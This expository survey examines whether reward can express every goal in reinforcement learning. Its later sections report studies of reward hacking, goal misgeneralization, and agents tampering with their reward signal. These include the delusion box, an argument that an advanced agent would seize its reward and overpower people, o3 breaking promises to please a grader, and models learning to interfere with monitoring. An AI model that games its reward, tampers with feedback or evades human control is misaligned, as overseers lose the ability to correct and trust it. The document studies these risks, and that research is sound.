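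| Independence | $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for $p$ above 0 | Deliver as many parcels as possible with at most a 10% chance of an accident |
| Continuity | If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ for some $p$ | Never accept any extra risk of a death |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories never reverses the preference between them | Press the same button in both rooms |

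The second example breaks transitivity because the preferences can run in a circle, which no set of numbers can reproduce. Suppose three cleaning robots rank A, B, C for speed; C, A, B for quietness; and B, C, A for thoroughness. A beats B on speed and quietness, B beats C on speed and thoroughness, and C beats A on quietness and thoroughness.

The parcel example is less obviously unreasonable. A slow route delivers 5 parcels with no accidents, and a fast route delivers 10 with a 20% chance of an accident. The company prefers the slow route because the fast one exceeds its 10% limit on accident risk. If a coin toss decides whether the robot goes out at all, the slow route delivers 2.5 parcels on average, and the fast route delivers 5 with a 10% chance of an accident, which the limit allows. The company then prefers the fast route, although the coin toss doesn't change either route.

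Continuity fails when one outcome is infinitely bad. Let $A$ be an excellent day, $B$ a dull day and $C$ a death. Continuity requires some probability of death at which the designer would be indifferent between getting $B$ for sure and a gamble between $A$ and $C$. If she prefers the dull day however small the risk of death, no such probability exists.

The fifth axiom is the new one. Write $t \cdot A$ for lottery $A$ with one more step $t$ in front of it. For every step $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

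$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

Putting $t$ first multiplies the difference in value between $A$ and $B$ by $\gamma(t)$, so the difference may shrink but cannot reverse. If $\gamma(t)$ is 1 and two histories are equally likely, the designer must not care which of them $t$ delays.

A ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a reward $r(t)$ for each step such that the value of a history $h$ obeys

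$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

with $u = 0$ for the empty history, and the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. The rewards are unique apart from their scale. Breaking even one axiom rules out any such reward.

This is more general than the usual return, because the discount may differ from step to step. The designer can also apply the discounts herself and send rewards that the agent simply adds up, which fits Legg and Hutter's undiscounted sum. But each reward then depends on all the earlier discounts as well as on the present step.

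### Steps that multiply later rewards

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace the fifth axiom with a weaker one called memorylessness: what has already happened must not affect which of two futures is better. Together with the first four axioms, this gives

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h)$$

where the multiplier $m(t)$ can be any positive number, including one above 1.

Suppose that in a game each coin is worth 1, and a star is worth nothing itself but doubles the value of every later coin. A star followed by a coin is then worth 2, while a coin followed by a star is worth 1. These preferences are memoryless, because the star doubles the value of all futures alike and so doesn't change how they rank. A plain sum of rewards would make the two orders equal, and a fixed discount below 1 would favour taking the coin first. To express the preferences correctly, the designer needs to multiply all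 rewards after the star by 2.

The plain sum works only under a stronger condition, additivity, which implies that each part of a history can be improved without regard to the others. Under a still stronger condition, only the first and last states matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics. The value of a history is then $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the difference between the potentials of its last and first states. Safe shaping rewards take this form when there is no discounting.

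### Two rooms and two buttons

Abel and colleagues studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the present state and action (and perhaps the next state). They proved that in some environments, some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. A simple case has two rooms, one after the other, each with a black button and a white button. The designer wants the agent to press the same colour in both rooms, either black or white.

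Let $r_1(x)$ be the reward for pressing $x$ in the first room and $r_2(y)$ the reward for pressing $y$ in the second. The return is $V(x,y) = r_1(x) + \gamma r_2(y)$, so whatever the rewards are,

$$V(\text{black},\text{black}) + V(\text{white},\text{white}) = V(\text{black},\text{white}) + V(\text{white},\text{black})$$

because both sides contain the same four terms. Suppose the two matching policies are both optimal, with return $V^*$. The left side is then $2V^*$, so the right side is too. Neither mixed policy can earn more than $V^*$, so each must earn exactly $V^*$, which makes them optimal as well. Letting the matching policies earn different amounts would not help. If both earned more than both mixed policies, the left side would be larger than the right.

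The difficulty disappears if the reward can depend on the past:

| First room | Second room | Return if every press earns 1 | Return if only a second press that matches the first earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 2 | 1 |
| Black | White | 2 | 0 |
| White | Black | 2 | 0 |
| White | White | 2 | 1 |

Legg and Hutter allow such rewards, since in their model the probability of the next reward depends on the whole history. The same method works for every goal that satisfies the first four axioms. After each step $t$, the designer pays the change in the value of the history so far:

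$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the value $u$ assigns to the whole history, because the intermediate values cancel. A change in $u$ can be negative, while Legg and Hutter's rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the task has a fixed length, the designer can instead give a single reward at the end, equal to the value of the whole history rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. That makes the reward sparse, and so harder to learn from.

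The other drawback is that, in the worst case, the designer has to remember the entire history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* warns that it may be impossible for any limited agent or observer to compute the reward. In the two-room example, the designer has to remember only one bit, the colour of the first button. If the state includes this bit, a Markov reward works again.

Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward that made all the acceptable policies optimal and the others worse. The share of sets with such a reward fell as the acceptable policies became more varied. If the designer knows the environment, an efficient algorithm can either find a suitable reward or show that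 none exists. Some of the failures are artificial, though, such as a task that requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches, where the choice of action cannot affect the outcome.

Expressing a task as a reward is harder when the designer does not know the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring that the agent always be able to return to its starting point. In a known building, the designer can penalise every place with no way back, but no ordinary reward function works in every building, because whether a place has a way back depends on the layout. This does not affect Legg and Hutter's framework, where the tester specifies each environment together with its rewards, but someone sending a robot into an unfamiliar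 building would first have to find the places with no way back.

### Goals that avoid risk

Skalse and Abate point out that most people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000. If we model this preference by valuing money at, say, its square root, the certain sum is worth about 949 and the gamble about 707. Ranking gambles by their expected value on this scale satisfies the first four axioms, but in general no Markov reward can reproduce the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards rank all possible histories in the same order only if one return is a rescaled or shifted version of the other, which the square root of a return is not.

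If the reward function keeps track of the total money earned, the designer can set each reward equal to the increase in the square root of that total. The first $900,000 then earns a reward of 949, and the next $900,000 earns only 393. In the appetite model of animal reward, each pellet is also worth less than the one before.

Some kinds of caution cannot be expressed as a reward. Suppose a designer scores a gamble by its average minus its variance, a measure of how widely the results spread. She prefers a certain 4 to a certain 0. But an even chance of 4 or 0 has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2, and she prefers a certain 0 to it. Adding the same chance of 0 to both options has reversed her preference, which violates independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* suggests that giving the reward memory can solve this problem. Doing so can make her favourite policy optimal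 in a particular environment, but it cannot reproduce her ranking of these gambles.

### One number for several objectives

A self-driving taxi has several objectives, including safety, punctuality and low energy use. In a 2021 paper claiming that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that one reward can represent a weighted combination of such objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that weights cannot capture every sensible compromise between objectives.

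Suppose a taxi has three possible policies:

| Policy | Safety | Punctuality | Weighted total, with weight $w$ on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | $10w$ |
| Fast | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With any weights, either the cautious or the fast policy has a total of at least 5, so the balanced policy never has the highest total. But a designer who judges a taxi by the weaker of its two scores would choose the balanced policy. Skalse and Abate prove that if a rule for combining several rewards can be reproduced by a Markov reward, it can be reproduced by a weighted sum of those rewards. No weighted sum reproduces this designer's rule, so no Markov reward can.

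A reward with memory can help if she judges each day's driving by its weaker score. She can then give that score as the reward at the end of the day, which is 4 for the balanced policy and 0 for the others. If she instead judges by the weaker of the two long-run averages, a taxi that chooses between the cautious and fast policies by coin toss each morning averages 5 on both scores. She therefore ranks it above the balanced policy, even though she ranks the cautious and fast policies below the balanced one. This violates independence, so no reward can express her preference, with or without memory.

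*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can express some goals that one cannot. In the two rooms, suppose one reward is 1 for pressing black in the first room and −1 for pressing black in the second, and another reward is the reverse. Without discounting, both totals are zero or above only when the buttons match, so an agent that does not choose at random will do what the designer wants if it keeps them there. This is a different rule from maximising a sum.

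Multiple rewards can express more goals than a single reward can, but according to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, the additional goals all violate at least one axiom. The parcel company violates one by reversing its preference after an irrelevant coin toss, which is a reason to doubt its rule. But an axiom is a standard for goals, and somebody who knowingly rejects it still has a goal, even though a reward cannot express it.

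Vamplew and colleagues make two further arguments that are weaker as objections to the fifth premise. An agent that sees separate scores for safety and punctuality can adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change, whereas an agent that sees only the total has to start learning again. This is an advantage, but in Legg and Hutter's framework the agent can receive the separate scores as observations. They also argue that animals have no single objective, since pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. That argument concerns the second reading of the hypothesis, and it is not decisive even there, because in the appetite model a single measure of distance from the body's ideal state can combine many needs.

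### Outcomes that are infinitely bad

Some goals put one thing strictly above everything else. For example, a medical robot may have to put not killing anyone above saving any amount of time. Such a ranking violates continuity but can satisfy the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that such rankings can be represented by a list of numbers instead of a single utility. The designer compares two lists by their first numbers and looks at the second numbers only if the first are equal.

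*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extended this result to tasks with many steps. If only one kind of outcome is infinitely bad, two numbers are enough, the probability of avoiding it and, ranked below it, the expected reward. In the paper's example, an agent gives up a large reward on one side when the other side is safer, but goes for the reward from a position where both sides are equally safe. The best policies for such ranked rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, unlike the best policies for goals with a constraint like the parcel company's.

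Even with a very large penalty for a death, the robot would accept a small risk of one to deliver more medicine. If the reward is −1,000,000 for a death and 1 for a delivery, the robot would accept an extra one-in-two-million risk of a death for one more delivery. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but does not bring it to zero.

In a given environment, though, a penalty can be large enough to give avoiding deaths absolute priority. Suppose the robot has a finite number of policies, their returns before the penalty differ by at most 100, and their risks of causing a death are either equal or at least 0.001 apart. Any penalty above 100,000 then ranks the policies exactly as the designer wants. She has to know these figures to choose the penalty, and the same penalty may be too small in another environment. She may also decide against an absolute priority, since the robot would give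 up any number of deliveries to lower the risk by one in a billion.

### Can real numbers rank every goal?

Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that some goals cannot be expressed as a reward because rewards are real numbers. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that any positive number, however small, will exceed any other number if it is added to itself enough times. In an endless series of songs, each might be significantly more beautiful than the one before, and one further song might be significantly more beautiful than all of them. If a significant improvement must add at least 1 to the reward and the first song has a reward of 0, the hundredth song after it has a reward of at least 100. Songs in the series will eventually have higher rewards than the best song, whatever reward the designer gives it.

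She could avoid this by giving rewards of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on for the series, and 1 for the best song. These rewards are in the right order, but the gaps between them shrink towards zero. Real numbers can put any list of outcomes in order this way, so Alexander's argument is about the size of the gaps as well as the order. The gaps matter when the agent has to gamble, because they determine which risks it will take.

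The songs are only an illustration, since nobody knows whether musical beauty works this way. Alexander gives a firmer example from logic, in which each theory in an endless series can prove that the previous one is free of contradictions, and a further theory can prove the same of the whole series. An agent whose task is to write down strong theories would face the same problem as the composer.

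Alexander also argues against replacing an infinite reward with a large finite one. Suppose an agent can press a red button, which always pays 1, or a blue button, which pays an infinite reward on each press whose number is a power of two (1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on). If the infinite reward is replaced with 1,000,000, then after blue press 1,048,576 the next payment is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the agent would earn more by pressing red in that time. The designer could make the payments grow with the waiting times, but Alexander objects that this amounts to programming the answer into the reward, which is possible only because the example is so simple.

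Alexander is right that some goals involve differences that real-valued rewards cannot preserve. He concludes that reinforcement learning with such rewards will probably not produce artificial general intelligence, because a generally intelligent agent could at least attempt tasks with these goals. This conclusion does not follow, because an agent trained with ordinary rewards to follow instructions can attempt a task it receives in words, even if no real-valued reward would represent the task exactly.

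He suggests either telling the agent which of two behaviours is better, instead of sending it numbers, or using a larger number system that includes infinite quantities, such as the surreal numbers, though he admits they are hardly practical. It is unclear how much the choice of numbers matters more generally. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) ask whether a framework that allows only rewards of 0 and 1 is equivalent to one that allows all real numbers, and leave the question open.

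### Options that nobody can compare

The completeness axiom requires a designer to be able to compare any two options, though the designer may be indifferent between them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that every goal meets this condition. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that some values, perhaps including happiness and justice, have no common measure. More ordinary experiences, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast, may not have one either.

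Slightly improving one option can distinguish indifference from incomparability. Someone who is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast should prefer the breakfast if it comes with slightly better coffee. Someone who cannot compare them may still have no preference. A reward function cannot represent this second case. If both options earn 5 and the better coffee raises the breakfast to 5.1, the agent must prefer the breakfast.

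A defender can reply that an agent has to do something, so somebody must eventually settle the comparison. The designer can fill in the missing preferences however she likes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that there is usually more than one way to do this, so the finished reward contains choices that were not part of her goal. Those choices are harmless if she really has no view about the cases they affect, but not if she wanted the agent to stop and ask her.

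### What a reward of 7 means

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, propose treating rewards like the words of a language, with a ranking of policies as their meaning. A reward of 7 has meaning only in comparison with the other rewards on offer and under a rule for combining rewards over time and across chance outcomes. Two different sets of rewards can mean the same thing, as when a designer adds potential-based rewards without changing the best policy.

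Abel and Ho compare eleven such languages for goals and count eight as more expressive than Markov reward. One of the eight is temporal logic, in which a designer can write conditions such as "first this, then that". Researchers often turn these conditions into a reward machine, a small device that tracks relevant events and gives rewards based on them. For the two rooms, it would only have to track the first button. Markov rewards remain popular largely because they make it easy to calculate how good each state is.

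On this account, Legg and Hutter's fourth premise, that reward has the simplest possible meaning, holds only for an agent that already has the rule for combining rewards. Their reward-maximiser is designed with this rule, but it still has to try other actions to find out how good a reward is, because a reward of 0.3 may be the best available in one environment and poor in another.

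## When the agent learns a different goal from the one intended

A designer may write a reward function that expresses her goal exactly and still get an agent that pursues something else. The agent receives only the rewards that its own actions bring, not the function itself, and those rewards may be consistent with other goals besides hers.

Suppose the owner of an office trains a robot to put litter in the bin. Her training can go wrong in three ways:

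| Problem | What happens | Reward the robot gets |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is badly specified | A sensor gives a reward for each item that enters the bin, so the robot tips the bin out and fills it again | High |
| The rewards fit several goals | The reward is right, but the bin stood by the door throughout training. When the owner moves it, the robot still drops litter by the door | Low |
| The robot pursues the signal itself | The owner gives rewards by pressing a button, and the robot takes the button and presses it | High |

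The office stays dirty in all three cases. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separates the first two by the reward the agent gets. An agent with a badly specified reward scores well on that reward, but an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the robot that refills the bin and the robot that presses the button both achieve their broad goal, but the robot at the door does not.

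Sensible beliefs can lead to a bad reward function. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. An owner who wants a clean floor may reward her robot for picking things up, because that usually makes the floor cleaner. The robot then has a reason to knock cups off desks so that it can pick them up. Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. Learning the reward function from people instead of writing it by hand does not remove the danger. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* notes that the learned function is only an approximation and may overlook side effects.

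### The coin at the end of the level

The robot that goes to the door resembles a well-known agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The game generates its levels automatically, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. But in training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

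The reward function was correct, since it paid for the coin and for nothing else. But "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward in every training level. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the coin brings the reward and $E$ the hypothesis that reaching the end does. Both predict every training reward perfectly, so after $n$ levels

$$\frac{P(C \mid n \text{ levels})}{P(E \mid n \text{ levels})} = \frac{P(C)}{P(E)} \times 1^n$$

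and a million levels leave the odds where they started. A neural network does not calculate these odds, but it faces the same limit: rewards that are equal under two goals cannot favour either. Which one it learns then depends on which its design makes easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

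In CoinRun, agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, because running to the end of those levels might earn no reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of each level.

The problem was harder to fix in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position near the corner during training helped, but the agents kept relying on its usual position until the area in which it could appear was quite large. A designer therefore cannot easily tell in advance how much variety is enough. She also has to vary the right thing, since the varied obstacles in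 CoinRun did not help while the coin stayed in the same place.

It can be hard to tell from ordinary scores that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. But a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, just by running into it. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent, ACE, did learn to go for the coin. It kept learning in the test levels, although it received no rewards there.

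An agent can also mistake a means for the end. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents collected keys and got a reward for each chest they opened with one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them.

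The CoinRun agent was trained using two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference to them. But when the experimenters made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times, away from the area with the critic's highest estimates. Saying that the agent had a single wrong goal is therefore a simplification.

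The experiments with pigeons raised a similar difficulty, since an animal with a low score may be unable to do the task or may be doing a different one. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a rule that serves no goal. In a small grid, a path to the target's former location was about eight million times as probable if the agent was pursuing a goal. A path on which the agent got stuck was more probable if it was following a rule that serves no goal. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for large environments, though.

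### The delusion box

The owner can correct the robot's attachment to the door by moving the bin during training, but it is harder to stop an agent from pursuing the reward signal itself. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem with ideal agents modelled on AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable reward-maximiser. Everything such an agent receives first passes through a "delusion box". At each step, the agent chooses an action and writes a program for the box, which can change the world's output before it reaches the agent. This output includes the reward, so the agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

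Whether it should do so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects without using the box if there is one. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because it pays 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

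$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

A robot that earns an average reward of 0.5 by clearing up litter will have switched by the time it is two thirds sure, and one that earns 0.9 will have switched by the time it is 91% sure. Neither robot has malfunctioned, because switching is the correct way to maximise reward.

Ring and Orseau gave the box to three other ideal agents: one with a built-in goal, one that tried to predict its inputs, and one that sought knowledge. They argue that only the knowledge-seeker would avoid constant use of the box, because it learns little from inputs it has written itself. The agent with the built-in goal fails because its goal is defined by what it observes, so false observations satisfy it.

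Bill Hibbard proposed utility functions that evaluate the agent's model of the world instead of its inputs. This removes the agent's reason to tamper with its inputs, but it requires the agent to have an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and could shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

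Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can overwrite the agent's program. With the box, a reward-maximiser gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step for as long as its program survives. In the special case they analyse, the best reward-maximiser therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can change the rule that computes the reward, or it can falsify the information that the rule uses. For example, the office robot could reprogram a litter counter, or it could cover the counter's camera with a photograph of a clean floor. The paper proposes design principles that remove the incentive for each kind of tampering.

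### Six premises for tampering

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already discovered the delusion box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explain why a capable agent would go looking for something like it. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards could equal either the number on the box, which is what the designers care about, or the number the camera records, since the two have always matched so far.

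To find out which explanation is right, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent gets a reward of 1, the first explanation is wrong. From then on, the agent tries to maximise what the camera sees. The argument rests on six premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
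2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth the cost.
3. It does not begin with a strong bias towards the explanation that its designers intended.
4. It can test the two explanations cheaply.
5. It is possible for the agent to gain lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would defeat people who tried to stop it.

The first four premises lead to the experiment with the paper, and the last two to the conclusion that the agent would eventually leave no energy for us. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary of the argument in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would never stop trying to make its future rewards more certain, and could always use more energy to protect the camera from people, asteroids and cosmic rays.

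In CoinRun, an experimenter can separate the coin from the wall, and the agent can then learn from the rewards which one it is meant to reach. The same remedy does not work when the agent might take the reward signal itself as its goal, because every reward arrives through that signal. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal.

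The designer could press a second button to invalidate some tampered rewards. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says of a similar idea that the agent could adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, namely that the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing that button. He thinks it might still be worth investigating whether such measures could make the unwanted hypothesis too complicated for an agent to consider.

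Cohen expects the third premise to fail for a chess program, because "winning brings reward" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell. That difference in simplicity doesn't protect a robot that has to understand cameras and computers for its work. The fourth premise fails if the agent looks only a few steps ahead, because a test then gives up too much of the reward it cares about.

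Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that maximizes only the reward in its current episode. It would run on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends if the operator leaves, so any power the agent gains outside the room comes too late to increase that reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent eventually collects reward at least as well as a person and does not seek outside power. It may still give the operator convincing but wrong answers, and no real computer could run it.

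### Does a trained agent seek reward?

All of this assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner disputes that assumption for agents that acquire their behaviour through training. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. The office robot would be one if it chose the button over a clean floor.

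Turner argues that rewards change an agent during training, but that the agent need not come to value them. When the robot drops a can in the bin and gets a reward, training strengthens the computations that led to this action. Those computations were about cans and bins, so the robot becomes more inclined to put cans in bins. Suppose it later works out that the button produces rewards. Nothing in its training has given it a reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would make it more inclined to press it again, and it would then pick up less litter.

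Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. In CoinRun, it selected for reaching the end of the level. There are proofs that some learning methods converge on the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything often enough. A real robot can't do this, because trying every possible action would soon destroy it.

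Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that real trained agents become more like AIXI as they improve. In 2023 he added a note that limits his essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for an agent that predicts the reward from each plan and carries out the best one, because its designer has made reward its target.

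An agent may also have to look for rewards after its initial training. In the interview, Cohen imagines one that plays each of a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds working out what brings reward and then pursue it. Every agent in Legg and Hutter's framework has to do the same. A robot that has finished learning and only clears up litter does not need to think about reward, so Turner's argument is more convincing for this robot than for the game player.

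Watching agents do their usual tasks cannot settle the dispute, because both kinds of agent do tasks that bring reward. An experimenter has to change what the agent believes about the reward and see whether its behaviour changes, much as Adams and Dickinson changed the value of a rat's food. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by training language models on invented documents about what the grader (the system that scores the model's work) rewards.

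Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run that focused on capabilities. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completed tasks, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. In another experiment, the researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed scoring. This raised the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's preference from 33% to 86%.

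A model that carried out habits of finishing tasks or keeping promises would not change its behaviour so much when the grader changed. The results therefore count against the broadest version of Turner's claim. They do not show that these models are reward optimisers in his sense, because following a grader's preferences is different from tampering with the grader. A model might also take those preferences as evidence of what its developers want, which would make it closer to an action-signalling learner. A clearer test would offer the model reward for leaving the task undone and doing something it knows its developers do not want.

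Language models may be a special case because they are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have a concept of reward for it to strengthen. A robot that starts with random weights has no such concept. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse how pretraining affects his argument.

### The same exploit with different instructions

A language model rewarded for exploiting a flawed score may also learn other kinds of misconduct. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a simple open-source environment in which models learn to exploit the scoring through reinforcement learning. The experimenters repeated each version of the training four or five times, then tested the models for other misconduct, including interference with monitoring. Models that had learned to exploit the score behaved worse on these tests than before. Training in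 an environment without the flaw reduced this misconduct.

A change of wording called inoculation prompting also made the bad behaviour spread less. The developer leaves the flaw in place but adds a sentence to the training prompt that asks for or permits the exploit, then removes that sentence after training. Suppose the office robot understands language and is told to clean the office. Rewarding it for tipping out the bin then trains it to defy its instruction. If it is told instead to raise the count on the sensor by any means it likes, tipping out the bin earns the same reward but follows the instruction. This difference may explain why the method works.

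The wording seems to matter most when it is part of the prompt. The same experimenters tried to give a model a belief that would have the same effect, by training it on invented documents before the reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour suggested that it had acquired the belief, but learning the exploit still made it behave worse elsewhere. The documents had already made its behaviour somewhat worse before the reinforcement learning, mainly on the monitoring test.

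Wichers and colleagues (2025), in one of two papers called *Inoculation Prompting*, offer an explanation based on how much training has to change the model. Suppose the flawed score favours a model that uses the exploit in every attempt. If the model does so in 10% of attempts under an ordinary prompt, training has to add 90 percentage points. If a prompt that permits the exploit raises the rate to 80% before training, training has to add only 20, so there is less change to carry over to ordinary prompts. Prompts that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training should therefore protect better, and this held in their experiments. Developers can use this to compare many candidate prompts before they train anything.

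Finding a strong enough prompt can be difficult. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often failed to bring out the behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt, and the most effective told the model to play a villainous and wicked adviser.

A model trained with an inoculation prompt still learns the bad behaviour. The other *Inoculation Prompting* paper (2025) trained models on examples of insecure code, under a prompt that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Training on such examples without this prompt can make a model behave badly in general. The models trained with it behaved normally when they were later given no special prompt, or one that called them helpful and honest. But the prompt "You are evil" brought the bad behaviour back, and prompts that mentioned writing code, even secure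 code, did so to some extent. The models had learned to behave badly under a somewhat wider range of prompts than the researchers wanted.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) separated wanted from unwanted behaviour more precisely. Most of its training examples showed both together, but a small number showed only the wanted behaviour, and the researchers gave these ordinary prompts without the inoculation. The models then kept more of the wanted behaviour and showed less of the unwanted behaviour, though they would still produce the latter on request.

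Training a model to exploit a score does not always make it behave badly in other ways. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese open model, on 605 demonstrations of exploiting a score, mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. On 150 new tasks with flawed scoring, its rating for exploitation rose from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. On 56 questions that test for bad behaviour in general, its rate of bad behaviour was between 0.8% and 1.4%, compared with 0.45% for the original model. This model and the ones trained on insecure code learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, so *Shallow Beliefs* provides more direct evidence. But the effect of a flawed score depends on the model as well as on the wording.

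For AIXI, a prompt would be only a clue to which actions will bring reward, and a sentence permitting an exploit would not change how much reward the exploit brings. A language model, by contrast, already connects words with ways of behaving, and each reward adjusts those connections. The same reward for the same action can therefore strengthen obedience under one instruction and disobedience under another. A designer has to consider both what she asked for and what she rewarded to know what goal she is giving such a model.

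## Universal intelligence: a definition built on reward

Anyone who wants to use an agent has to ask which goal it has learned, but measuring its intelligence doesn't require this if the score depends only on the reward it collects. An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level then gets a low score. Legg and Hutter built such a measure from their informal definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had to decide how to score an agent in one environment, which environments to include, and how much each should count.

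### From a sentence to a formula

An agent's score in one environment $\mu$ is its expected sum of rewards, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$. It lies between 0 and 1 because the rewards in an admissible environment never add up to more than 1.

Legg and Hutter wanted as wide a range of environments as possible, but they could not include every conceivable rule for producing observations and rewards. Most such rules have no finite description, so no tester could run them, and they contain hardly any pattern for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore include only computable environments, whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. There are infinitely many of these, and they can be arbitrarily complicated. They can also involve chance. The Two Coins Game is computable because a short program can calculate that each coin has an even chance of landing heads, even though no program can predict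 the tosses.

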